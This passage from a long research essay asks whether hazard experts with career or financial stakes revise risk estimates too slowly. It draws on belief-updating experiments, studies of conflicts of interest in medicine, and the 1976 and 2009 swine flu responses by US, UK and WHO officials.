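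The £10 prize affected what some people reported. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of their estimates, so they could hedge against losing the prize by overstating the chance of the cheaper urn. Participants did this more when the payment table made the opportunity obvious. After a correction for this hedging, their beliefs looked the same as everyone else's. The financial stake had changed their answers but not how they learned. Blame asymmetry might similarly affect only an expert's public statements.

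### How consistent the results are

Researchers have often failed to find the asymmetry even when participants' self-image is involved. Drobner (2025), in *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, lists nine economics experiments on such beliefs. Two found stronger responses to good news, two to bad news, and five found no difference. Drobner writes that no single explanation fully accounts for these conflicting results.

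More recent results remain mixed. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud (2023) repeated and extended one of the experiments that had found no difference, and again found no evidence of bias in people's beliefs about their absolute performance. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, used a new design and found a strong asymmetry.

Some of the disagreement may come from when participants expect to learn the truth. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2022) gave 200 people an intelligence test and noisy information about their rank in a group of four. Those who knew they would learn their true rank during the experiment updated neutrally, while those who knew they would never learn it favoured good news. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants also gave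 unfavourable signals less weight, even though they knew they would learn their true rank four weeks later.

In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2021) varied how important an intelligence test seemed to 419 participants. Some read evidence that such tests predict professional success, and others read evidence that cast doubt on this. The first group updated their beliefs about their performance more optimistically. People who received bad news about their performance also tended to decide that doing well on the test mattered less. An expert could similarly protect their self-image by accepting that a virus is mild and deciding that it had never been central to their work.

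If these results carry over to hazards, experts are likely to be most biased about dangers that are central to their identity and whose true size nobody will learn for a long time. A forecast of next month's hospital admissions is likely to be less biased than an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this century.

### Is reassuring evidence good news or bad news?

A virologist may have reasons both to welcome and to resist evidence that a virus is mild. The experiments on good and bad news therefore support opposite predictions, depending on which reasons are stronger.

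Psychologists have often asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes, such as developing a disease, and then shown them how common those misfortunes are among similar people. Drobner lists fifteen studies in psychology and neuroscience, fourteen of which found that people responded more strongly to good news, such as a lower risk than they had expected, than to bad news. If hazard experts behaved like this, they would accept reassuring evidence too readily. But one of the fourteen found that the bias was weaker among people who felt threatened, and an expert in the middle of an epidemic may well feel that way.

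The method is also disputed. Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three versions of the task with a total of 300 people, using events that were neither good nor bad. The same apparent bias appeared even though there was nothing to be optimistic about, which suggests that the task's design could produce it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to repeat this result with new data but did not find the bias, and they said the earlier analysis contained statistical errors. They have an intellectual stake in the dispute, since one or the other is the first author of six of the fifteen studies.

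People seem to treat good news about the world more neutrally than news about themselves. In an experiment with more than 1,500 participants, people trusted good news about cancer survival, infant mortality or other people's happiness no more than bad news. The estimate ruled out a bias a third as large as the one found for politics and for people's own performance. A virologist's wish for a world without pandemics may therefore do little to offset a wish to have been right about the risk.

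*How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, by Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, found a pattern closer to the one a career stake might produce. The researchers told people that warming would probably be either less or more severe than scientists had thought. People who doubted that humans were changing the climate responded to the reassuring news but not to the alarming news. Strong believers responded more to the alarming news than to the reassuring news, and the reassuring news moved them less than it moved the doubters.

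No one had assigned these people their beliefs, however, and strong believers may have had honest reasons to distrust reassuring claims. They also differed from the doubters in many other ways, and probably few of them made a living from climate change.

### From a laboratory stake to a career

The forensic experiment is the most relevant to hazard experts because it used professionals, realistic files and a risk estimate. Neither two days of training nor a professional duty to be objective prevented the bias.

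A career is a much larger stake than one consulting job, so its effect might be larger too, and it may grow over time. One of the economics experiments that Drobner reviews found no asymmetry right after the feedback but a shift towards optimism later, possibly because people had suppressed the bad news. In another, people became more overconfident when they were paid to persuade others that they had done well, and this made them more persuasive. Many hazard experts spend part of their careers persuading governments and donors that a danger is serious.

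But the $80 prize suggests that the effect of a stake does not have to grow in proportion to its size. Hazard experts also work among colleagues who can check their reasoning over months or years, whereas each forensic expert scored the files alone. And a court case has two sides, which may make experts feel they belong to a team. A university virologist might not feel this, although one at an agency that exists to fight a single virus might.

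The forensic effect is hard to convert into a change in probability, because the size of a 0.85 standard deviation gap depends on how much experts disagree with one another. Suppose one standard deviation in virologists' estimates multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. A gap of 0.85 standard deviations would then multiply the odds by about 2.3, the difference between an estimate of 6% and one of 13%. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to stand down, but the calculation assumes that the bias would be as large in judging viruses as in scoring offenders.

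Murrie's team varied the stake among experts, and the economists measured updating after each new piece of evidence, but none of these experiments did both. To do both, researchers could ask virologists to estimate a virus's risk, randomly offer some of them a year's work on preparing for it, and then show everyone a survey of known quality. Half would see a reassuring result and half an equally strong alarming one. If the job offer reduced the response to the reassuring survey but not to the alarming one, the stake would have weakened only downward revisions.

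## Studies of working experts

Researchers who study working experts cannot assign them careers. Many compare the statements of experts who have a particular interest with those of experts who don't, or count what a field publishes after strong evidence goes against one of its claims. Very few ask experts for a probability both before and after the evidence arrives. The study that comes closest asked psychologists about psychological effects, not hazards.

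### Psychologists and replications

During the 2010s, groups of laboratories repeated prominent psychology experiments with much larger samples. Three of these projects together covered 51 findings and reproduced only 55% of them. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) tested whether psychologists change their minds, using effects from one of the three projects and from other large replications.

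McDiarmid analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to faculty members. Before the replication results came out, each participant read summaries of three original studies. One of the original studies had found that Americans, unlike people in Hong Kong, tended to place a rich person further north than a poor one on a map of an imaginary city. Participants estimated how large each effect really was and how likely it was to be more than trivial, meaning a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the replication results and answered again.

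McDiarmid calculated how much each person should have changed their beliefs by first turning their initial pair of answers into a bell curve of the effect sizes they thought likely. Suppose a psychologist's best estimate is 0.25 standard deviations, with an 85% chance that the effect exceeds 0.1. The bell curve that fits both answers has a spread of about 0.145. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error (the likely size of its sampling error) of 0.05. Bayes' rule averages the two estimates, weighting each by one divided by the square of its spread or standard error. The replication gets a weight of 400 and the psychologist's earlier estimate a weight of about 48. The new best estimate is about 0.07, and the chance that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%. A psychologist who was more certain at the start would have a narrower curve and should change their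 estimate less.

Under this model, confidence should have fallen in 1,285 cases. In those cases, the average probability psychologists gave to the effect being real fell from 63% to 28%, when it should have fallen to 5%. In the 898 cases where confidence should have risen, the average rose from 68% to 80%, when it should have reached 97%. Psychologists therefore updated too little in both directions, making about 60% of the change they should have when the evidence went against an effect, but only about 40% when it supported one. If they had been protecting published findings, their downward revisions should have been the weaker ones.

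The psychologists' shortfall may partly reflect a general human tendency to under-react to strong evidence. If one treats the averages as one person's beliefs, a fall from 63% to 5% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 30, and the psychologists responded as if the ratio were about four. Augenblick and colleagues' participants, who had no stake in the answer, also under-reacted to strong signals.

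McDiarmid measured the stake with a single question, which asked how far participants wanted future research to support or refute each finding, from one (strongly wanted it refuted) to five (strongly wanted it supported). When confidence should have fallen, people who were more invested in a finding lowered their estimates more, by about eight percentage points for each step up the scale. That could be because they started higher and had further to fall. In an unplanned analysis, psychologists who began with equal confidence ended about two points higher for each step. Someone who strongly wanted a finding to survive would therefore finish four to five points above someone with no preference, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about twice that. Even the top of that range is well below the 23-point gap between psychologists' final estimates and the model's.

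In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the research, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) concluded that updating was "not undermined by personal investment". Two other results support this conclusion. McDiarmid asked some participants in advance how they would respond to possible results. For results that should have lowered their confidence, they predicted it would end at about 31%, and it ended slightly lower. The same participants also rated the replications' methods before and after learning the results. Those who had believed strongly in an effect did not clearly become more critical when the replication went against them, although the data could not rule out a small tendency to do so. Under Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, their ratings should have become harsher.

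McDiarmid gives several reasons for caution:

- Psychologists may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open-minded.
- They read summaries, not full papers, which could have made them move less than they normally would.
- The model treats a replication as a direct test of the original effect, whereas a participant might reasonably think that a change of setting or population explains the different result.
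- People's beliefs may not follow a bell curve. For the shortfall to vanish, though, the curves would have to be about 2.75 times narrower than the model assumed.

Doubts about the replications cannot fully explain the gap between the participants and the model. Even when participants gave a replication the highest possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original, they stopped at 17% on average, compared with 4% under the model.

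The evidence may have caused only part of the fall from 63% to 28%. Participants answered the same question twice, a year apart, and those who happened to overstate their confidence the first time would tend to give a lower figure the second time, even without new evidence. McDiarmid could not measure this effect because every participant saw the replications before answering again.

This design has most features of a good test: a prior estimate from each person, evidence whose strength the researcher can calculate, a graded measure of the stake, and a comparison with people who had no preference. But wanting a finding to hold up is a much weaker stake than depending on it for a salary or a reputation. Most psychologists could stop believing the imaginary-city finding without any effect on their jobs.

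### Drug-industry ties and swine flu

Financial stakes are easier for an outsider to verify. Mandeville, O'Neill and colleagues (2013), in *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*, looked for them among scientists whom British newspapers quoted on swine flu. They read 425 articles published in 12 national papers from April to early July 2009, when the government was deciding how much antiviral medicine and vaccine to buy. The articles quoted 61 named academics. Two researchers who had not rated the quotations then searched for grants, fees, consultancies and shares that linked each academic to drug or biotechnology companies over the previous four years. They found ties for 18 of the 61. Only three of the articles told readers about a possible conflict.

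The academics made 74 statements about the risk that the researchers could compare with an official assessment:

| | Above the official assessment | Same or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics with industry ties | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Academics without known ties | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 44 | 30 | 74 |

Academics with ties gave a higher assessment than the official one 78% of the time, compared with 31% for the others, which makes them about two and a half times as likely to do so. The odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities, is 7.8 from the raw counts. Mandeville and colleagues put it at 5.8 after allowing for some academics having made several statements.

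Industry ties were also more common among academics who promoted the companies' antiviral drugs (7 of 10) than among those who did not comment on the drugs (10 of 47).

These figures do not establish that money made experts exaggerate the pandemic, although they are often used as evidence that it did. The official assessment was only a benchmark, and an academic who went above it in May 2009 was not necessarily wrong given what was known then, even though the pandemic later proved milder than earlier ones. Companies may also seek advice from researchers who already consider influenza dangerous. The scientists with ties were fewer than a third of the academics but made 61% of the statements, so a few people whom journalists often called could have had a large influence on the result. Mandeville and colleagues call their work a scoping study because of its small sample, and they add that journalists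 may look for views that differ from the official one.

The study cannot show how well academics updated their estimates, because it has no estimate from any of them before the outbreak and does not track how each one's statements changed as reports of mild illness accumulated. An academic with industry ties could have started with a very high estimate, lowered it by the right amount, and still been above the official figure in June.

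The comparison group is also poorly suited to testing the effect of career stakes. The study compares people with and without a stake in selling flu drugs, but many people in both groups probably had a career stake in flu. An academic with no company money may have spent thirty years studying it. Researchers could use the newspaper archive for a better test by comparing each academic's first statement with later ones and sorting the academics by how much of their work concerned influenza.

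### Specialists who judge their own field

Researchers can use medical guidelines to study professional stakes that do not depend on company money. Doctors disagree about whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms. Radiologists read mammograms for a living, so a recommendation to screen sustains demand for their work.

Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012), in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, examined 12 guidelines on screening women aged 40 to 49, with 178 physician authors in all. Five of the eight guidelines that recommended routine screening had a radiologist among their authors, compared with none of the four that did not recommend it.

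This apparently strong pattern rests on only 12 guidelines. Norris and colleagues estimated that the odds of recommending routine screening were about six times as high when a radiologist was on the panel, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to infinity. A value at the lower end would mean that radiologists made a recommendation to screen less likely. The interval has no upper limit because no panel with a radiologist opposed routine screening.

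Two other results were firmer. Primary care physicians made up 38% of authors on guidelines that favoured routine screening, compared with 90% on guidelines that did not. Guidelines were also more likely to favour screening when their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

Declared financial conflicts do not seem to explain the split. Yee reports in *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* that a group led by Tyler Combs of Oklahoma State University found such conflicts equally rare among authors on both sides. However, a radiologist's ordinary salary would probably not count as a declared conflict.

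Specialists could favour screening for reasons other than protecting their jobs. A radiologist sees the tumours that a scan catches early, while a family doctor spends more time with patients who have had a frightening false positive. Each might honestly generalise from the cases they see. A guideline also depends on value judgements as well as evidence, such as how many false alarms one early diagnosis is worth, so two panels could agree on every probability and still make different recommendations. Norris and colleagues recorded only the recommendations. They had no record of earlier beliefs to compare them with, and could not tell from a panel's recommendation which member had argued for what.

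In a 2012 paper in the Journal of Clinical Epidemiology, Panagiotou and Ioannidis removed one of these difficulties by asking everyone about the same evidence. They asked researchers who had published studies on whether men with more insulin-like growth factor in their blood are more likely to develop prostate cancer, and specialists in research methods, to interpret a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) on that question. Researchers whose own studies had found a significant link were more likely than the methodologists to believe that a strong association existed.

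Respondents had to judge whether the true odds ratio was above 1.20, and the evidence left room for disagreement. *Circulating insulin-like growth factor peptides and prostate cancer risk*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies of the main protein, put the odds ratio at 1.21 for each standard deviation increase, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.36. The studies varied greatly, and those that measured the protein before cancer developed tended to find weaker links. An author with a positive result might have trusted it too much, or known of a good technical reason to discount the negative results. Methodologists, who are less likely to favour an answer, are also less likely to know how the blood tests went wrong.

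Panagiotou and Ioannidis measured something closer to a career stake than the wish McDiarmid asked about, because the authors they studied had published a result. But nobody knows what those authors believed before they saw the summary. They may have started out much more confident than the methodologists and changed their views just as much.

### Claims that survived their refutation

A field's publications can show how its experts respond to evidence over a decade or more. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) followed the claim that vitamin E prevents heart disease. Two observational studies published in 1993 had found roughly 40% fewer cardiovascular events among people who took it. In January 2000, the large randomised HOPE trial found no benefit. Its confidence interval excluded any reduction in risk larger than 5%.

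Tatsioni and colleagues sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies and classified each one's view of vitamin E. In 1997, 77% were favourable, falling to 57% in 2001 and still 50% in 2005. The odds of an article being favourable were about one-twelfth as high in general medical journals as in specialty journals. A career stake would produce this difference if specialists have more invested in their field's claims.

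Support also persisted for two other contradicted claims. In 2006, about ten years after large trials had contradicted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer, 10 of 16 articles that cited the best-known review of the idea were still favourable. That year, 29 of the 47 articles that cited a leading study of oestrogen and dementia were also favourable, two years after a major trial had contradicted it. Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen argued that the trials had used the wrong dose or form, or had started treatment too late. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that many of these arguments may be valid, but consider their wide range consistent with "a belief that is defended at all cost".

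The percentages understate how much the literature changed. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled every third citing article from 1997, every second from 2001 and all from 2005. Scaling up their samples gives about 120 favourable articles in 1997, 64 in 2001 and 28 in 2005. Some of that decline is normal, because most papers receive fewer citations as they age. But by 2006 the vitamin E studies were receiving only 20% as many citations as in 1997, compared with 55% for other articles from the same journal and year. Many researchers who stopped believing in vitamin E probably stopped writing about it, which would leave believers overrepresented among those who still cited the old studies. Tatsioni and colleagues also examined 29 articles from 2005 selected for citing HOPE, and only six were favourable.

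Whether an article cited the contrary evidence also mattered a great deal. Among articles that cited the 1993 studies, the odds of being favourable were about one-twentieth as high for those that also cited HOPE as for those from 1997. Articles that did not cite HOPE showed no clear change from 1997. With beta-carotene, nine of the ten favourable articles cited none of the contrary trials. The researchers who wrote them may have known about the trials and chosen not to cite them, or they may have worked on cells and animals and never read the trials. Researchers who had not seen the evidence could not have given it too little weight, so the remedy might be to make sure that specialists read the trials.

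Counting articles is therefore a weak substitute for asking people. Tatsioni and colleagues had strong evidence and knew when it arrived, but they had no record of what any individual believed and could judge an author's stake only by the type of journal. The vitamin E claim was also about a benefit. A specialist who gave it up would lose a treatment, whereas a hazard expert who accepts evidence of lower risk loses a threat, and these losses may not be equally painful.

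### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared their small subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists had lived. A computer program defined the subfields by the subject matter of articles, so that friendships and citations would not determine who belonged.

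After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison fields. Papers by everyone else rose by about 9%, and within five years this increase had offset the decline. Most of the growth came from people who had previously worked in other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

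The prospect of challenging a famous person seems to have been enough to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues did not find that stars had generally used control over grants or journals to exclude them. There were signs that surviving collaborators could still limit entry in some close-knit fields, or where they held influential positions in funding or publishing.

If hazard research works the same way, an estimate might stay high because few people want to challenge the expert who made it famous, even if that expert is willing to listen. This effect would come from how other people respond to the expert's standing, so measuring how the expert revises their own views would not detect it.

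A scientist's death is not evidence of lower risk, however, and more papers by newcomers do not prove that the star was wrong. Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and grants, so they cannot tell whether anyone's beliefs changed. They note that earlier researchers found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Their explanation is that scientists eventually lose too much by ignoring a revolutionary idea, while ordinary disputes leave more room for personal influence. They warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics with its very large teams.

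### Whether intellectual interests are conflicts

Bero and Grundy would leave most intellectual interests out of the conflict-of-interest rules for guidelines and reviews, because these interests have no consistent direction and can't be eliminated, but others want the rules to cover them. Bastian (2019), in *Should we trust meta-analyses with meta conflicts of interest?*, argues that scientists have a conflict of interest when they choose and weigh their own studies in a meta-analysis. Bastian compares the practice to an "echo chamber" and doubts that the people responsible for a body of research are best placed to notice when the whole field has made a mistake.

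*Triangulating meta-analyses*, an article on research into a gene and depression, proposes that people who have published primary studies on a topic should not conduct meta-analyses of it. Neither should known critics, who face pressure to reach the opposite conclusion. The article concedes that this rule may be hard to follow in practice, and suggests that opponents could instead agree on a protocol and interpret the results together.

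The mammography study gives the reformers some support. An author's specialty and publication record helped predict the direction of the recommendation. Norris and colleagues wrote that guidelines may reflect their authors' "specialty and intellectual interests". Lisa Bero was a co-author, but accepting that result is consistent with rejecting the label, since one can think that specialty affects judgement without thinking that it should disqualify anyone. Individual radiologists cannot eliminate the interest that comes with their specialty, but whoever appoints a panel can choose how many radiologists sit on it.

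Unlike a ban on company money, an exclusion rule removes people because they have done the relevant research, and on a rare hazard they may be nearly the only ones who have. The rule also rests on the assumption that outsiders are neutral. *Analysis of decisions made in meta-analyses of depression screening* (Goodyear-Smith, van Driel and colleagues, 2012) describes two groups that reviewed whether doctors should screen patients for depression. Between 2001 and 2009 the groups published five reviews, and each time they reached opposite conclusions. This consistency suggests that at least one group's earlier views or methods were shaping its answers, but it doesn't show which group's. A newcomer to either group would have no published position to defend at first, but might soon acquire one.

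Requiring experts to declare their intellectual interests is milder than excluding them, though few medical journals do so. Declarations might help readers judge a risk estimate, but only if readers knew how much to adjust it, and nobody has measured the right adjustment for hazard experts.

### Higher estimates or slower revisions

The table shows how far each study meets the requirements of a good test.

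| Subject | Belief before the evidence | Strength of the evidence | Measure of the stake | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists and replications | Recorded for each person | Calculated | Wish for a finding to hold up | Psychologists with no preference |
| Swine flu in newspapers | None | Not measured | Drug-industry ties | Academics without known ties |
| Mammography guidelines | None | Not measured | Specialty and publications | Panels with other specialties |
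| Growth factor and prostate cancer | None | Same summary for everyone, but ambiguous | Own published results | Methodologists |
| Vitamin E and other contradicted claims | For the literature only | Strong | Type of journal | General medical journals |
| Deaths of leading scientists | None | No new evidence | Presence of a star | Similar fields whose star lived |

The studies of swine flu, mammography, prostate cancer and vitamin E all found that people closer to a subject, or to the companies that profit from it, tended to hold the view that suited their position. Only McDiarmid measured how much individuals changed their beliefs, and found that investment made little or no difference. One possible explanation is that experts with a stake differ from others more in their higher starting estimates than in how strongly they respond to evidence. Researchers who questioned experts only after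 the evidence appeared might then mistake a high starting estimate for stubbornness.

Another possibility is that the psychologists had too little to lose. Their evidence was also unusually clear, since the replications had large samples and methods set in advance. Hutmacher and colleagues expect motivated reasoning to be most common when evidence is ambiguous, as it was for prostate cancer and for swine flu in the spring of 2009. The vitamin E literature fits this explanation less well, because specialists still defended the claim despite strong trial evidence, though nobody knows how many others had changed their minds and moved on to other topics.

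The evidence on seniority is no clearer. *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, which compared study results across many disciplines, found that early-career researchers were more likely to overestimate effects, while prolific and highly cited authors were not at greater risk of bias overall. These results don't fit the idea that scientists become more biased as they grow attached to their past work. Young researchers have fewer past claims to defend but often need a striking result to get their next job, so their stake may lie more in new findings than in past ones.

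## The 2009 swine flu pandemic

In 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, spread around the world but proved much less deadly than experts had feared. Governments and WHO issued dated assessments throughout, which show how quickly each lowered its estimate of the severity as the evidence improved. Many of the officials involved also knew about the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

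### The 1976 vaccination programme

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died. On 12 February, the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of them, including the one who died. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests indicated the virus had spread between people and infected more than 200 recruits, but that investigators found no cases in the surrounding area. David Sencer was then the CDC's director, and Donald Millar worked under him on the vaccination programme.

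Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced the plan in March. Manufacturers had just finished making the next season's flu vaccine in fertilised eggs. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for months. This was a good reason to decide quickly whether to make a vaccine, but it didn't require such an early decision on whether to use it.

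Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to study what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they identified seven main features of the decision-making, including overconfidence in theories based on little evidence and a failure to deal with uncertainty in a way that prepared officials to reconsider. In the closing chapter, *Reflections*, they criticise Sencer for combining manufacture and mass vaccination in a single decision with a two-week deadline. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited for a second outbreak before using it.

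Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist on the government's vaccine advisory committee, favoured this course. The committee never answered the question he put to Sencer, which Neustadt and Fineberg reconstruct roughly as follows: what evidence, about which things and by when, would make us change course, and to what?

By late June, no swine flu had appeared anywhere else, including the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was nearing its peak. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had supported the programme in March, now argued for waiting. He proposed keeping the vaccine ready and training volunteers to vaccinate whole neighbourhoods within a day or two if the virus returned. Sencer replied that flu could spread too fast for this to work, and most of the advisers agreed with him.

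The quiet spring was only modest evidence of safety. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 there was an outbreak at Fort Riley in April, but widespread outbreaks did not follow until late summer. The absence of cases should still have lowered the estimated risk somewhat, but officials had never given an estimate. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. As long as Cooper told Ford that a pandemic was possible but its probability was "unknown", Ford had no grounds for changing course.

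Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials suspended them on 16 December because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. They had not stopped the programme earlier despite ten months without an outbreak, which made even a small risk from the vaccine hard to justify.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that officials who must act on very limited data set points for formally re-evaluating a programme. Sencer objected that officials had in effect done this in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought his objection partly fair, but replied that reviewers also need a written list of the original assumptions to check. Without one, Ford could not see which reasons for the programme had weakened.

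The case provides only limited evidence about career stakes. Neustadt and Fineberg list "preexisting personal agendas" among the things that strengthened officials' conviction. Within a day of the CDC's discovery, Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent flu researcher, predicted in the New York Times that a pandemic was imminent. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he defended his "unyielding position" on immediate vaccination as based on the science available. But Sabin, who also had a great reputation and a public position to defend, changed his mind in three months.

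A false alarm could also damage the career of the person who raised it. Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Sencer and Millar later accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating deserved "serious question and debate", but still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

### Britain's worst-case figures

On 27 April 2009, British ministers learned that Mexico had reported 878 cases of the new flu and 149 deaths, though only 18 of the deaths were confirmed as H1N1. Taken at face value, these figures implied a death rate of about 17%. Three days later, the United States had 91 confirmed cases and one death, and the virus appeared mild outside Mexico. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the UK's response, gives a chronological account of what ministers and their advisers knew.

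The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of outside experts, first met on 5 May. It said there was not enough information to conclude that the virus would cause only mild illness. By 19 May it thought the death rate was probably near the lower end of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%.

In July, the government began publishing what it called a "reasonable worst case" to help hospitals and local services plan:

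| Date published | Share of population falling ill | Death rate among the ill | Worst-case deaths | UK deaths recorded around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 | 10 (6 July) |
| 3 September | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 60 (21 August) |
| 22 October | 12% | Not stated | 1,000 more | 137 (29 October) |

The worst case fell by more than two-thirds in seven weeks and by about 95% in the next seven. The September revision lowered the death rate and cut the share of patients expected to need hospital treatment from 2% to 1%, but kept the share of people expected to fall ill at 30%. The October figures imply that the death rate fell again, to roughly 0.013%, while the share of people expected to fall ill dropped by more than half. On 30 November, SAGE agreed that the country would not reach even the October worst case. By 18 March 2010, the UK had recorded 457 deaths, about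 320 of them after the end of October.

Many of the scientists behind these figures had worked on pandemic flu for years, so they had a career stake in the hazard. They still cut their published worst case to a small fraction of the original in 14 weeks. SAGE did not pay its members and met only during emergencies, so it had no permanent staff or budget that depended on swine flu remaining serious. This may have made revision easier, but there was no second committee with a larger stake to compare SAGE with.

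Two large reductions in a row could occur without under-updating, because a worst case is meant to be near the top of the range of possible outcomes. It usually falls as that range narrows, even if the experts' best guess stays the same. The July figure also combined pessimistic values for the share of people who would fall ill and the share of those who would die. If there was a 5% chance of each being that high, and the two were independent, the chance of both was 1 in 400. Several people told Hine that combining worst cases in this way made the scenario vanishingly unlikely.

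It is unclear whether SAGE could have lowered the figure sooner. On 2 July the UK had about 7,900 known cases and four deaths, a death rate of around 0.05%, well below the 0.1% to 0.35% range used two weeks later. But this rate could have been too low, because cases had recently been doubling in about a week and deaths come later than diagnoses, or too high, because many infections were too mild to be recorded. Scientists needed to know how many people had caught the virus, and Hine recommended exploring blood surveys of the population to find this out earlier in future.

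Hine also heard complaints that SAGE relied too heavily on mathematical modelling. Some interviewees thought doctors and public health staff who dealt directly with cases understood the virus's severity better but had too little influence on the advice.

Private and public estimates also differed. Once the first wave had ended, the modellers produced what Hine calls "very accurate" forecasts of the second. The government never published these forecasts. It continued to issue only worst-case figures, which it said were not predictions, but many people still thought it expected 65,000 deaths. Blame asymmetry would produce this difference between estimates, but so could hospitals' need for a worst case to plan for. Hine also found no one who had argued persuasively for publishing anything else.

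### Precautions that outlasted the estimate

Britain's precautions continued after its estimate of deaths fell. Vaccination began on 21 October, the day before the worst-case estimate dropped to 1,000 further deaths, and four weeks later ministers extended it to healthy children under five. Young children were more likely than other groups to need hospital treatment if they fell ill, and the vaccine had only just become available, so this was not necessarily a failure to accept the lower estimate.

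In June, when they knew much less, ministers had decided how much vaccine to buy. They signed contracts for 132 million doses, enough for two per person, because scientists expected everyone to need both. Trials showed in October that one dose was enough for most people. The contract with Baxter Healthcare had a break clause, which the government used in December. The contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no such clause, but ministers suspended deliveries in January, and in April the company agreed to supply just under 35 million doses instead of 90 million. Williams (2010) reported in Public Finance that the response cost £1.2 billion in total, more than half of it spent before the pandemic.

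SAGE met for the last time on 11 January 2010. England's National Pandemic Flu Service, which let people get antiviral drugs without seeing a doctor, closed on 11 February, and the special arrangements for supplying those drugs ended on 1 April. British officials had ended almost all of their emergency response within about four months of agreeing that the pandemic had peaked.

### WHO and the word "mild"

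WHO raised its alert quickly. According to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010), WHO's Emergency Committee of outside experts first met on 25 April 2009, and WHO declared an international public health emergency. WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 4 of its six-phase pandemic scale on 27 April, to phase 5 two days later, and to phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June. The upper phases described how far a virus had spread between countries and regions, not how many people it killed.

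On 11 May 2009, WHO called the disease "overwhelmingly mild outside Mexico" but warned that this could change. By early June, Keiji Fukuda, its senior flu official, was reluctant to call the infection mild and preferred "moderate". Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, was still calling the pandemic moderate in January 2010, when the southern hemisphere had been through a full flu season and the northern wave was receding.

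WHO could fairly have called the 2009 pandemic "mild" by its earlier standards. It had used the word for the 1968 pandemic, which killed about a million people when the world's population was little more than half its 2009 size. Before 2009, its best-case scenario for a new pandemic was between 2 million and 7.4 million deaths. The CDC estimated that swine flu killed between 8,870 and 18,300 Americans in its first year, compared with about 36,000 in an average flu season, though those who died of swine flu were much younger.

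WHO had also decided in advance what would count as improvement. Its April 2009 guidance defined a "post-peak" period, in which flu had fallen below its peak in most countries with adequate surveillance but another wave remained possible. Alexander had wanted something close to this in 1976. After the Emergency Committee's eighth meeting, on 1 June 2010, Chan announced that the most intense activity had probably passed in many parts of the world, but WHO stayed at phase 6. It declared the pandemic over on 10 August, fourteen months after it began phase 6 and more than eight months after SAGE agreed that the British epidemic had peaked.

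WHO therefore had regular reviews and a written criterion but did not use the category it had created. Setting points for reconsideration, as the General Accounting Office recommended after 1976, may be necessary, but it was not enough in this case.

### The charges over industry money

On 3 June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe published a report, written mainly by the British member of parliament Paul Flynn, that accused WHO of promoting a false pandemic, partly for the benefit of drug companies. The report said that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to include a mild virus and had avoided scrutiny that would have revealed its advisers' conflicts of interest.

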